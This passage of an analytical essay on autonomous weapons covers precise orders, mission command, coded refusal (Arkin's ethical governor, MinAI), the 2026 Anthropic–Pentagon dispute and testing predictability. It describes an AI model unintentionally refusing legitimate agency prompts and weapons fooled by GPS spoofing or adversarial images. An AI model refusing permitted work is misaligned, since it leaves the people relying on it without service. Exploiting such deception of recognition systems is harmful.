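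The area in which a tank could be grows with the square of the delay. If the tanks drive across country at 30 kilometres an hour, that area is about 20 square kilometres after five minutes. After 20 minutes, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. This is nearly twice the search area of LOCAAS, the munition that Pentagon leaders had thought too risky to field. The number of other vehicles that a drone might mistake for one of the ten grows roughly in proportion to the area.

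The brigade could have written a different order, but each alternative has a problem. An order to strike set coordinates would have sent the drones to an empty field. An order to attack any tank of that model within 10 kilometres for the next half hour would cover the scattered tanks, but the swarm would then be an autonomous weapon and would need approval as one. If the order were to keep the tanks from crossing a river, the swarm might destroy the bridge, which the commander may have been planning to use.

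What the commander wanted also matters, and it can be more or less than the literal order. Suppose the commander wanted to stop these tanks from attacking at dawn. They are still dangerous after they scatter, so a swarm that turned back because there was no formation would follow the order's wording without doing what the commander wanted. If the commander only wanted to break up an advance, the tanks' flight has already done that, and nobody would want the swarm to chase them into a village. The order is worded the same way in both cases. A human subordinate who had been at the briefing would probably know which case it was, or would call and ask.

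The Pentagon's policy judges the outcome partly by intent. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets", including collateral damage beyond what fits the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A swarm could therefore follow its order to the letter and still produce the result the policy is meant to prevent, so literal obedience isn't enough even by the Pentagon's own standard.

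Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator. That is probably the best default for the swarm, and a fairly simple machine can follow it, but both detecting the problem and asking for input can be difficult. The software must first detect that the situation no longer fits the order. Seeing three tanks instead of ten is not enough to establish that, because the other seven may be under camouflage nets. Asking an operator requires a radio link, which the enemy may be jamming. The Pentagon met the same difficulty with LOCAAS. Work writes that a data link could have solved the problem but would have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack.

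### The limits that make an order precise

Designers can narrow a broad order by building limits into the weapon. According to Work, the American armed forces restricted their autonomous weapons mainly by target type, search area and search time. A cap on the number of attacks, an abort command and a way for the weapon to disable itself can narrow the order further.

- A list of permitted target types keeps the weapon from attacking anything else. The software compares what its sensors detect with a stored library and does nothing without a match. This fails when the wrong object looks right. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, for example, and a decoy or an abandoned tank may match as well. The software also needs a threshold for how close a match must be. If the threshold is low, the weapon will attack lookalikes, and if it is high, the weapon will miss a real tank under branches.
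- A geographic boundary keeps the weapon away from a town or from friendly troops. The weapon has to know where it is, so an enemy who fakes GPS signals can shift the boundary without anyone noticing. Civilians can also move into the area after launch. Fuel is a poor substitute for a deliberate boundary: LOCAAS could search a larger area when the target was close, simply because it arrived with more fuel.
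- A time limit stops the weapon from acting on old information. Anything that flies has a limit of this sort because it eventually comes down, but a mine has none unless someone adds one. The limit is really a guess about how fast the situation will change, and a bus full of refugees can arrive in the first minute.
- A cap on the number of attacks prevents one error from repeating. A munition with a single warhead has a cap of one. A swarm needs its drones to share a running count, and if jamming separates them, each may count only its own attacks. The cap also does nothing to make the permitted attacks the right ones.
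- An abort command lets the commander act on news that arrives after launch. It is useless if nobody is watching, if the signal doesn't get through, or if there is too little time, as with the skeets. An enemy who can imitate the command can call off the attack, so the weapon has to check who sent it.
- Self-destruction or self-deactivation ends the danger from a weapon that has found no target. The weapon blows itself up or loses something it needs, such as battery power. These mechanisms sometimes fail. If one in a hundred did, a field of 10,000 mines would still contain 100 live ones, and nobody would know which. A mine that has only deactivated itself still contains explosive.

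Most of these limits take very little intelligence. The time limit needs a clock, the boundary a map and the cap a counter, and engineers can test all three thoroughly. This is good evidence for the part of the principle that favours simplicity. But the limits only contain the damage. Within them, the result still depends on how well the weapon recognises its targets, which is the hardest thing on the list to test.

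A limit is also useful only if it stays where the commander set it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) describes the requirements for Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme to test and field drone swarms quickly. The Pentagon asked companies for target recognition with "dynamic operator control" and for "in-field learning" that could adjust confidence thresholds and types of target during a mission. An operator who makes such a change is giving a new order, but if the software makes it in response to what the drones encounter, the swarm is changing part of the order it is supposed to follow.

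The Swarm Forge document says the drones will stay under "meaningful human command" with "minimal operator intervention". The two can be compatible, as with a missile that a person aims carefully and then leaves alone, but they are harder to reconcile if the definition of a target can change in flight. The document also acknowledges that the United States lacks a doctrine for using massed robots, and DefenseScoop found that it did not explicitly say how the programme would help fill that gap.

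### Detailed orders and mission command

Armies had to choose between narrow and broad orders long before they had robots. A detailed order specifies what a subordinate must do at each stage. Under mission command, or *Auftragstaktik* in German, the commander gives an aim and the reason for it, and the subordinate chooses the means. C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019) traces this approach to the Prussian army.

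The case for mission command is that plans go out of date. The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke wrote that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of Goose Green, a battle of the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed plan with fixed phases nearly led the British to disaster. The scattered tanks are the same problem on a small scale, because the order went out of date while the swarm was in the air.

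Officers who command drones also have reason to want broad orders because they cannot steer hundreds of machines one at a time. According to Breaking Defense (2026), a drone currently needs at least one trained person to direct it constantly during all but the most basic tasks. In January 2026, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for a group of unmanned vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wanted people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A mission order to a captain would cover much the same points. In November, the Pentagon announced further progress and presented the software as a way to reduce the operator's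 workload, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, told a panel in 2019 that mission command "really is a management of trust". A colonel trusts a captain because they have trained together, and because the captain understands why the aim matters and will have to answer for the result. None of these reasons applies easily to a machine. Robert Bunker, a security scholar at the US Army War College, points out in a paper summarised by the Association of the United States Army that the doctrine's founders had only humans in mind. He writes that machines have no morals or emotions and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. He recommends a full review of how the doctrine would work with armed robots, which suggests he thinks it is still an open question whether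 mission command can apply to machines.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks weapons for ground combat should be kept simple and do only what they are told. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos argues that soldiers infer intent and weigh context, whereas software compares sensor data with patterns it has learned, and that more data will not remove this difference. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

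The article's own story complicates its argument. In August 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy being in one place, and Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Human judgment failed despite all this information, and Ramos thinks that software flagging contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. But Ramos could tell the commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own, which a machine could not have done.

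Language models can already interpret vague instructions, but commanders have no way to be sure that a model will interpret an order sensibly in a fight unlike any it has been tested on. So far, they have more reason to trust a captain in that situation than a program.

Unlike the orchestrator, Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, expects orders to machines to become more detailed. A good order to people leaves them room to decide how to get the job done. An order to an autonomous weapon would have to list many more options in advance and authorise a course of action for each. Devitt models such an "advance control directive" on the documents in which patients set out how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide. The commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers and engineers, slowing down events that would be too fast to follow in combat.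 The directive would then set out what the weapon may do, what it must not do and when it must stop. In battle, the weapon would compare what its sensors detected with the situations in the directive.

The brigade could have used such a directive. It might say that if the tanks scatter, the drones may attack only those that a reconnaissance drone is still tracking, and that the other drones must return. This would preserve much of the commander's intent without requiring the swarm to understand it. The medical comparison is weak, however, because doctors and relatives can interpret a patient's directive when something happens that it doesn't cover, and a drone has nobody aboard to do this. Devitt acknowledges that such a contract might not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. It is probably best to have the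 weapon stop by default in any situation that the directive doesn't mention, even though it will sometimes miss a chance to attack.

The orchestrator has a different weakness, which is that it has to translate spoken orders into digital instructions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI had joined two companies competing to build voice-controlled swarm software. According to two unnamed people, its model would only turn a commander's spoken words into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm or in targeting authority. But if an officer says "hit the tanks near the bridge", the order doesn't specify the geographic boundary, the target list or the time limit. A program that fills in those details has helped to decide what the weapon may attack, even if it has no formal authority over targets.

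An officer can guard against this by having the software show its version of the order, with every limit filled in, and approving that version before launch. Devitt includes a similar step, in which the commander checks during simulation that the machines have received the order and interpreted it correctly. Donovan insisted that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. But the check will take time, and a tired officer may approve the twentieth order of the night without reading it.

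For now, a limited form of mission command looks workable for machines. A commander can give a swarm an aim and let it choose its route, its spacing and which drone goes first, because a poor choice there usually loses only a drone or some time. The order should still specify what to attack in as much detail as the commander can give, because a poor choice of target can kill people whom nobody meant to harm. This division fits the principle fairly well, but the swarm needs a good deal of intelligence to fly and coordinate, even with very little freedom over targets.

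*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* warns that new technology could also concentrate decisions at the top and end mission command among people, as senior leaders bypass their staffs and undermine the autonomy of lower-level commanders. A general who can give plain-language orders to every drone on the front has less need for a captain's judgment, even though the captain may be the only one who can see that the tanks have gone.

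## Whose orders a weapon should follow, and whether it should refuse any

A general who bypasses a captain also bypasses a person who could refuse the order. Soldiers have a legal duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any reasonable person would recognise as criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, lets a soldier accused of a war crime use superior orders as a defence only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the statute, an order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity is always manifestly unlawful.

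A soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders is narrow. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, and soldiers who disobey one do so at their own risk. The duty clearly covers an order to shoot prisoners, but it usually doesn't cover an order for an airstrike that might kill too many civilians, because the person who drops the bomb rarely knows enough to judge.

A weapon that does only what it is told could not refuse an order to kill civilians or decide to protect them, as some Americans did at My Lai in March 1968. American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers there, but some of the soldiers refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. A court-martial later convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder, even though he said he had been following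 orders.

### Fewer people to persuade

A rifle cannot refuse an order, but it needs someone willing to fire it. Anyone who wants to carry out a massacre or clear a square of protesters with rifles has to find many willing people. A swarm of drones that follow every order might need only one willing officer and a few technicians.

The historical evidence on how much protection refusal offers is mixed. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. China's leaders easily worked around his refusal by having other officers lead the troops in, and Xu went to prison. In Romania that December, the army stopped shooting at demonstrators and changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule collapsed. Obedient machines would matter most in cases like Romania, where the army's refusal was decisive, because they would let a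 ruler do without the army's consent.

Soldiers also disobey orders by looting, taking revenge and killing prisoners whom their commanders told them to protect. A machine that followed orders exactly would do none of that unless someone told it to, so replacing soldiers with obedient machines would probably reduce atrocities where commanders forbid them and make them easier to organise where commanders want them.

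The military objection is that a weapon able to refuse orders is no longer under command. A commander who calls for a missile to save a surrounded platoon has to know that it will come. A soldier who refuses can give reasons, and a superior can argue with him, bring in someone else and convene a court-martial afterwards, but none of this is possible with software. A civilian contractor who has never heard of the platoon may have programmed the refusal. Software that judged orders by its own moral standard would also be close to the film robot that Selva dreaded.

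This objection is strongest against a machine that works out for itself what is right, and much weaker against a missile that turns away from a hospital because the armed force decided in advance that it must. Such a missile is following an earlier order from a higher authority, like a soldier who obeys the rules of engagement rather than a sergeant's conflicting order. Researchers have proposed two ways of building such orders into weapons.

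### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believed that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. He, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype "ethical governor", which they described in a 2009 technical report, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which cuts the steam when the engine runs too fast. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

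1. The system turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is a tank" or "the target is inside a cemetery".
2. A program called the constraint interpreter compares those statements with a list of coded rules, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement for the mission. Each rule either prohibits an attack or obliges the robot to make one.
3. The governor blocks the attack unless no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does.
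4. If the attack passes, the governor looks for the combination of weapon, aiming pattern and release point that would do the least civilian harm while still destroying the target. If every combination would do more harm than the target's military value allows, it blocks the attack after all.

Step 3 makes holding fire the default. If *a* is a proposed attack, the rule is

permit(*a*) = (no prohibition forbids *a*) and (some obligation requires *a*).

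Even if nothing forbids an attack, it therefore stays blocked until a rule calls for it. In one of the team's simulations, based on a real decision by American forces in Afghanistan in 2006, an armed drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters were on the list of targets, but a rule prohibited attacking cemeteries, so the drone did not fire.

Writing the logic is easier than supplying its inputs. The interpreter can only work with the statements it receives, so if the vision software has labelled a farmer's hoe as a rifle, the farmer passes every test for a combatant. Step 4 also needs numbers for military value and civilian harm, and someone has to invent the scale that compares them. An engineer has to decide months beforehand whether killing a commander justifies killing two bystanders, which is no easier than deciding it at the time.

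Galliott and Scholz (2018), two Australian researchers who favoured something simpler, made a related criticism in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. They called Arkin's governor the most advanced attempt at "maximally-just" AI, which covers the full range of what is ethically permissible. They thought reasoning about that whole range, including proportionality, was prone to error, especially where rules or interests conflict. The one advantage they granted such a system was that it would carry out an ethically obligatory attack even if its engineers had never foreseen the need, but under the principle that weapons should do only what they are told, this is a reason to reject it.

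### MinAI

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz's design, which they call minimally-just AI or MinAI, cannot propose an attack. People choose the target by the normal process and give it to the weapon. On the way to the target, the weapon's software examines the area the warhead would affect. If it detects a protected object or behaviour that the targeting staff did not expect, it abandons the target order and switches to a failsafe instruction. The designers do not specify the failsafe, but a missile could steer for empty ground or come down with its warhead unarmed. *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of their paper, describes the mechanism as an "elementary suppressor" of lethal action that humans have ordered. Engineers can hard-code its constraints, so the weapon has far less to interpret than Arkin's robot.

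What MinAI must recognise ranges from trivial to very hard.

- Protected sites, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship, can be a list of coordinates, which takes no more intelligence than a geographic boundary does. A field hospital that opened yesterday won't be on the list.
- Protected symbols, chiefly the red cross and red crescent, require image recognition, which narrow AI does well in good conditions. The difficulty is time. Suppose the missile's camera spreads a 5-degree view over 640 pixels, and the software needs a cross to be 20 pixels wide. It could recognise a three-metre cross on a roof from about 1,100 metres, which leaves a missile flying at 250 metres a second a little over four seconds to turn away. For a one-metre cross on an ambulance door, it would have about one and a half.
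- Surrender is simple if the soldiers carry a radio beacon that signals it. White flags and raised hands are harder, particularly from above and at night.
- People who are too badly wounded to fight are the hardest. A man lying still may be unconscious, asleep or aiming a rifle. The conference version includes people who are out of the fight only "potentially".

These categories leave out most civilians. One of the incidents that Galliott and Scholz hope AI could prevent is a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. But the weapon they specify would still have hit the bridge, because a passenger train has no red cross on it and isn't a protected site, and nobody aboard is surrendering. If they added trains to the list, they would also have to add buses and cars, and sooner or later the software would have to weigh passengers' lives against the value of destroying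 a bridge, which is the sort of judgment they wanted to avoid.

An enemy could exploit MinAI by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz point out that this would be perfidy, the war crime of feigning protected status, and that planners could compare suspicious symbols with the Red Cross's own records. Their main defence is that the safeguard applies only to "unexpected" symbols. If the targeting staff already know about a false red cross, they can mark it as expected, and the weapon will log the decision and attack. This works only for symbols someone has noticed before launch, and it would also remove the safeguard from a real hospital that staff had wrongly dismissed as a fake.

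Defenders could also jam the missile or shoot at it. Galliott and Scholz reply that a humanitarian object would not be expected to defend itself, so a weapon under attack doesn't need the safeguard. This reply is too hasty, because a hospital in a defended city is covered by the same air defences as everything else there, and those defences will try to blind any missile that comes near.

The designers also consider adversarial images, pictures altered slightly so that recognition software misreads them. Someone might paint a red cross that a missile's camera detects but people cannot see, or add marks that look like ordinary weathering to a real red cross so that the software misses it. In one experiment, researchers put such marks on stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Another team repeated the test with a detector, which is software that finds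 the sign in the whole scene before classifying it, and the detector classified every sign correctly. The earlier team had cropped each picture by hand around the sign, which no missile could do. Galliott and Scholz found it difficult to conceive of a trick that would work from every angle, at every range and in every light, though they wanted more research. But later in 2018, other researchers printed stop signs that fooled detectors too.

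Even so, MinAI's mistakes don't make a weapon attack a target that no person chose. If the software misses a red cross, the missile does what it would have done without the software. If the software detects one that isn't there, the commander loses a missile and may lose the platoon that was waiting for the strike. The main risk to civilians is that officers may check targets less carefully if they think the missile will do it for them.

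A MinAI weapon that refuses a target is still doing only what it is told if the commander knows about the standing instruction that makes it refuse. Galliott and Scholz call this the ability to "disobey a target order", but the armed force built in that instruction and ranked it above the target order. The weapon does need more intelligence than hitting a coordinate requires. It is still as simple as its task allows only if that task is "hit this, unless it is a hospital", which the law of war already requires of the attacker. A weapon that reads surrender from body language fits the principle less well, since nobody can say in advance exactly what it will count as surrender.

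MinAI could not have replaced Hugh Thompson at My Lai, because the villagers wore no protected symbol, and it would not protect protesters in a city square for the same reason. Arkin's governor has rules about who is a combatant, so it might have blocked an order to kill the villagers, but a government that wanted them dead could have told its engineers to delete those rules. Xu Qinxian's superiors could imprison him, but they had no comparable way to remove his objections. Coded refusal guards well against mistakes, but it guards against the people in charge only if somebody else controls the code.

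### Intruders, superiors and suppliers

A weapon can obey a signal regardless of who sent it. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin took control of a small unmanned helicopter in New Mexico by transmitting false GPS signals. Although the aircraft was working properly, the signals made its navigation software register a climb, and it dived in response.

Even people who want weapons to obey want them to refuse orders from the wrong person. Galliott and Scholz suggest a gun that will not fire at people when an unauthorised user is holding it. American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s, so the crew that has the bomb cannot use it without a code from higher up. Such a lock only has to check the code, which takes no judgment. But it also gives control of the weapon to anyone who has the code, including an intruder who has stolen it.

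Suppliers have less obvious ways of controlling a weapon. A contract can forbid certain uses, and if the buyer breaks it, the company can complain or go to court. A company can also train an AI model to decline some requests, and the model will tend to decline them wherever it is installed. A company may also keep a remote connection through which it can update the product or switch it off. In 2022 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, was outside Ukraine's chain of command but turned down a Ukrainian request to enable the service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

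### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon fought over this question with Anthropic, the American company that makes the large language model Claude. The fullest public account of how the fight began is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". At first, the Pentagon saw no security risk in those terms. Its counterintelligence agency cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

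In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly that Claude was not good enough. Language models can produce answers their makers did not intend, and the danger grows when they act with little supervision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. In an email on 15 January, he wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess the department's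 operations. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also had a political argument, more about surveillance than weapons, and an essay he published that month called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". But he also said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

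Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

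He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, an under secretary, emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had negotiated with Amodei and had written the memorandum justifying the designation. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

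Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and struck them down in August. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

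### How the two courts differed

Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Congress wrote it after 2010 with foreign intelligence services and terrorists in mind. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. According to the evidence before Lin, once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not see what users typed, alter the model or shut it down. A new version would have to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon would test it first. The ban on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. By August the government had backed away from its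 claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The appeals court applied a different law, from 2018, and deferred more to Hegseth. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covered. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

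The two courts may disagree less about the facts than they seem to. A company that has no access to a model after delivery may still have trained it in ways that make it decline a request. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody suggested sabotage, but an unintended refusal during a battle would be as dangerous as a deliberate one.

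### The case for the Pentagon and the case for Anthropic

The Pentagon's best argument is about authority. Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a defense secretary, and a court-martial can try an officer, but none of them has similar control over a software company's usage policy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty. Even a well-meaning supplier would create that uncertainty.

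The uncertainty is real, because there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. It is unclear, for example, whether using Claude to help run an air defence battery in automatic mode would count as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, a crew under missile attack would have had to call Anthropic first, and no armed force could accept that. An analysis in Lawfare considered the designation legally weak but agreed that Claude raised some concerning questions about supplier reliability.

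Anthropic's best argument is that manufacturers ought to say when their product isn't fit for a purpose. An engine maker that knows its engine fails above a certain temperature should say so, and should refuse to sell it for use in a furnace. Anthropic asked for no role in choosing targets, and the Pentagon could have bought from somebody else. Anthropic objected to being punished for declining. In its October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the appeals court's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.

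A contract that permits "any lawful use" of a language model also permits the model to choose targets whenever Pentagon policy allows it. No American statute has required a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon's requirement of human judgment over the use of force comes from a directive that the secretary can rewrite.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". This supports Anthropic at least as well as the government, though both judges took it as support for the government. If the model is so unpredictable that the Pentagon can't trust its supplier, it shouldn't be put in charge of a weapon either, which is what Amodei had been saying about Claude.

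The Pentagon is right that a supplier should have no veto over a weapon in use, and the evidence before Lin suggests that Anthropic had none. Refusing to sell for a particular purpose is different, because the refusal comes before anyone depends on the product and leaves the chain of command intact. Treating that refusal as sabotage would discourage other companies from telling the Pentagon what their models cannot do, which is especially useful information for officers who want simple, reliable weapons.

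As of late November 2026, both rulings stood. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling. The appeals court's ruling left Claude excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

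### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

President Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions, or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means". The memorandum also orders a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

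The clause plainly rules out a remote off switch controlled by a supplier. It does not rule out MinAI, even if a manufacturer writes the software, provided the government approves the software and controls any changes. A usage policy like Anthropic's is a harder case because it gives a company no technical capability, but a court order enforcing it might prevent use, and the drafters may well have had that in mind.

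As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum also tells them to bring in models from several suppliers, which is probably the more useful protection, because a military with three interchangeable models would lose little if one company refused.

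The requirements for all AI systems that the agencies adopt include steerability and controllability. The memorandum defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues the objectives it is given. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A radar-hunting drone that cannot receive messages after launch could be very steerable but hardly controllable. A remotely piloted drone with odd behavior that training cannot remove would be the reverse. Neither definition requires a person to approve an attack.

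Steerability also does not determine whose objectives a system pursues. An intruder who gained access to a highly steerable model could redirect it completely, and so could an official with criminal intentions. The memorandum deals with intruders through testing and security measures, and with officials through the law. It forbids unlawful surveillance, makes commanders accountable and defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum "does emphasize the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's version, whose accompanying framework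 had prohibited certain uses outright, and put no comparable framework in its place.

Once suppliers have no say, only people in the chain of command can refuse to carry out an atrocity, and there may soon be fewer of them. An armed force could preserve some of this power to refuse without making its weapons more intelligent. The United States requires two officers to act together to launch a nuclear missile. A general could likewise need the agreement of officers from separate units to release an armed swarm, particularly at home, and any of those officers could refuse. Getting their agreement would take time that an air defence crew doesn't have, but a government that wants to send armed drones into its own streets can wait for it.

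## Whether simple weapons are more predictable

Officers who release an armed swarm need to know roughly what it will do, no matter how many of them have to agree to release it. Much of the case for simple weapons depends on this.

1. A simple weapon can do fewer things, so testers can check more of them.
2. Testing reveals limits within which people can trust the weapon.
3. Commanders can answer only for what they can foresee, so they should use weapons that testers have checked in this way.

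The argument that simple weapons are more predictable works well for a clock or a counter. It is harder to apply to a weapon that has to recognise a target, because a weapon with few possible actions can still face a huge variety of situations. A tank-hunting munition only chooses between attacking and not attacking, but its camera may be pointing at any stretch of countryside in any weather.

### Rules, classifiers and systems that learn

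A simple weapon might use a rule that treats an object in the sky as a missile if it is fast, is descending steeply and does not answer a radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft. Engineers can tell what this rule will do by reading it, and testers can try all eight combinations of its three yes-or-no conditions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for larger programs. Testers sort inputs into groups whose members should all produce the same behaviour, try one from each group, and concentrate on the boundaries between groups.

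Predictability is the strongest argument for simple weapons, but this advantage disappears quickly as engineers add rules, because even thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations.

A trained image classifier has no readable rule. Engineers show it labelled pictures, and training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until it labels most of them correctly. If the engineers then freeze the weights, the classifier is predictable in the narrow sense that it will generally give the same answer for the same picture. But testers cannot try every picture, because the number of possible greyscale pictures of 640 by 480 pixels has over 700,000 digits. Nor can they assume that a result for one picture holds for similar ones, since the classifier may give different labels to two pictures that look alike to a person. They can only test a sample and hope that the battlefield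 resembles it. A tank classifier is narrow AI, so a weapon that uses one can meet the demand for low intelligence and still be far harder to test than a fuze.

A system that keeps learning after it is tested may behave differently by the time a soldier uses it. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them. One is that test results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system. But a system with a lasting memory can start to behave differently without anyone touching its software, so nobody declares a change. They give the example of a program that maintains a picture of shipping and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The picture includes the program's own earlier guesses, which the new officer cannot tell from observations. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid, but it would also remove the reason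 for having the program.

They write about AI agents in command posts rather than weapons, and they inferred the problem from how the agents work instead of measuring it. The Pentagon wants drone swarm software that can adjust its own target types during a mission, and the same problem would affect that software. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests when a change creates a new operating state, but someone has to notice the change before those tests can happen.

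### How many trials it takes

When testers cannot read the rule, they have to count failures. Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how high *p* could be before such a clean run became very unlikely, with a chance of only 5%:

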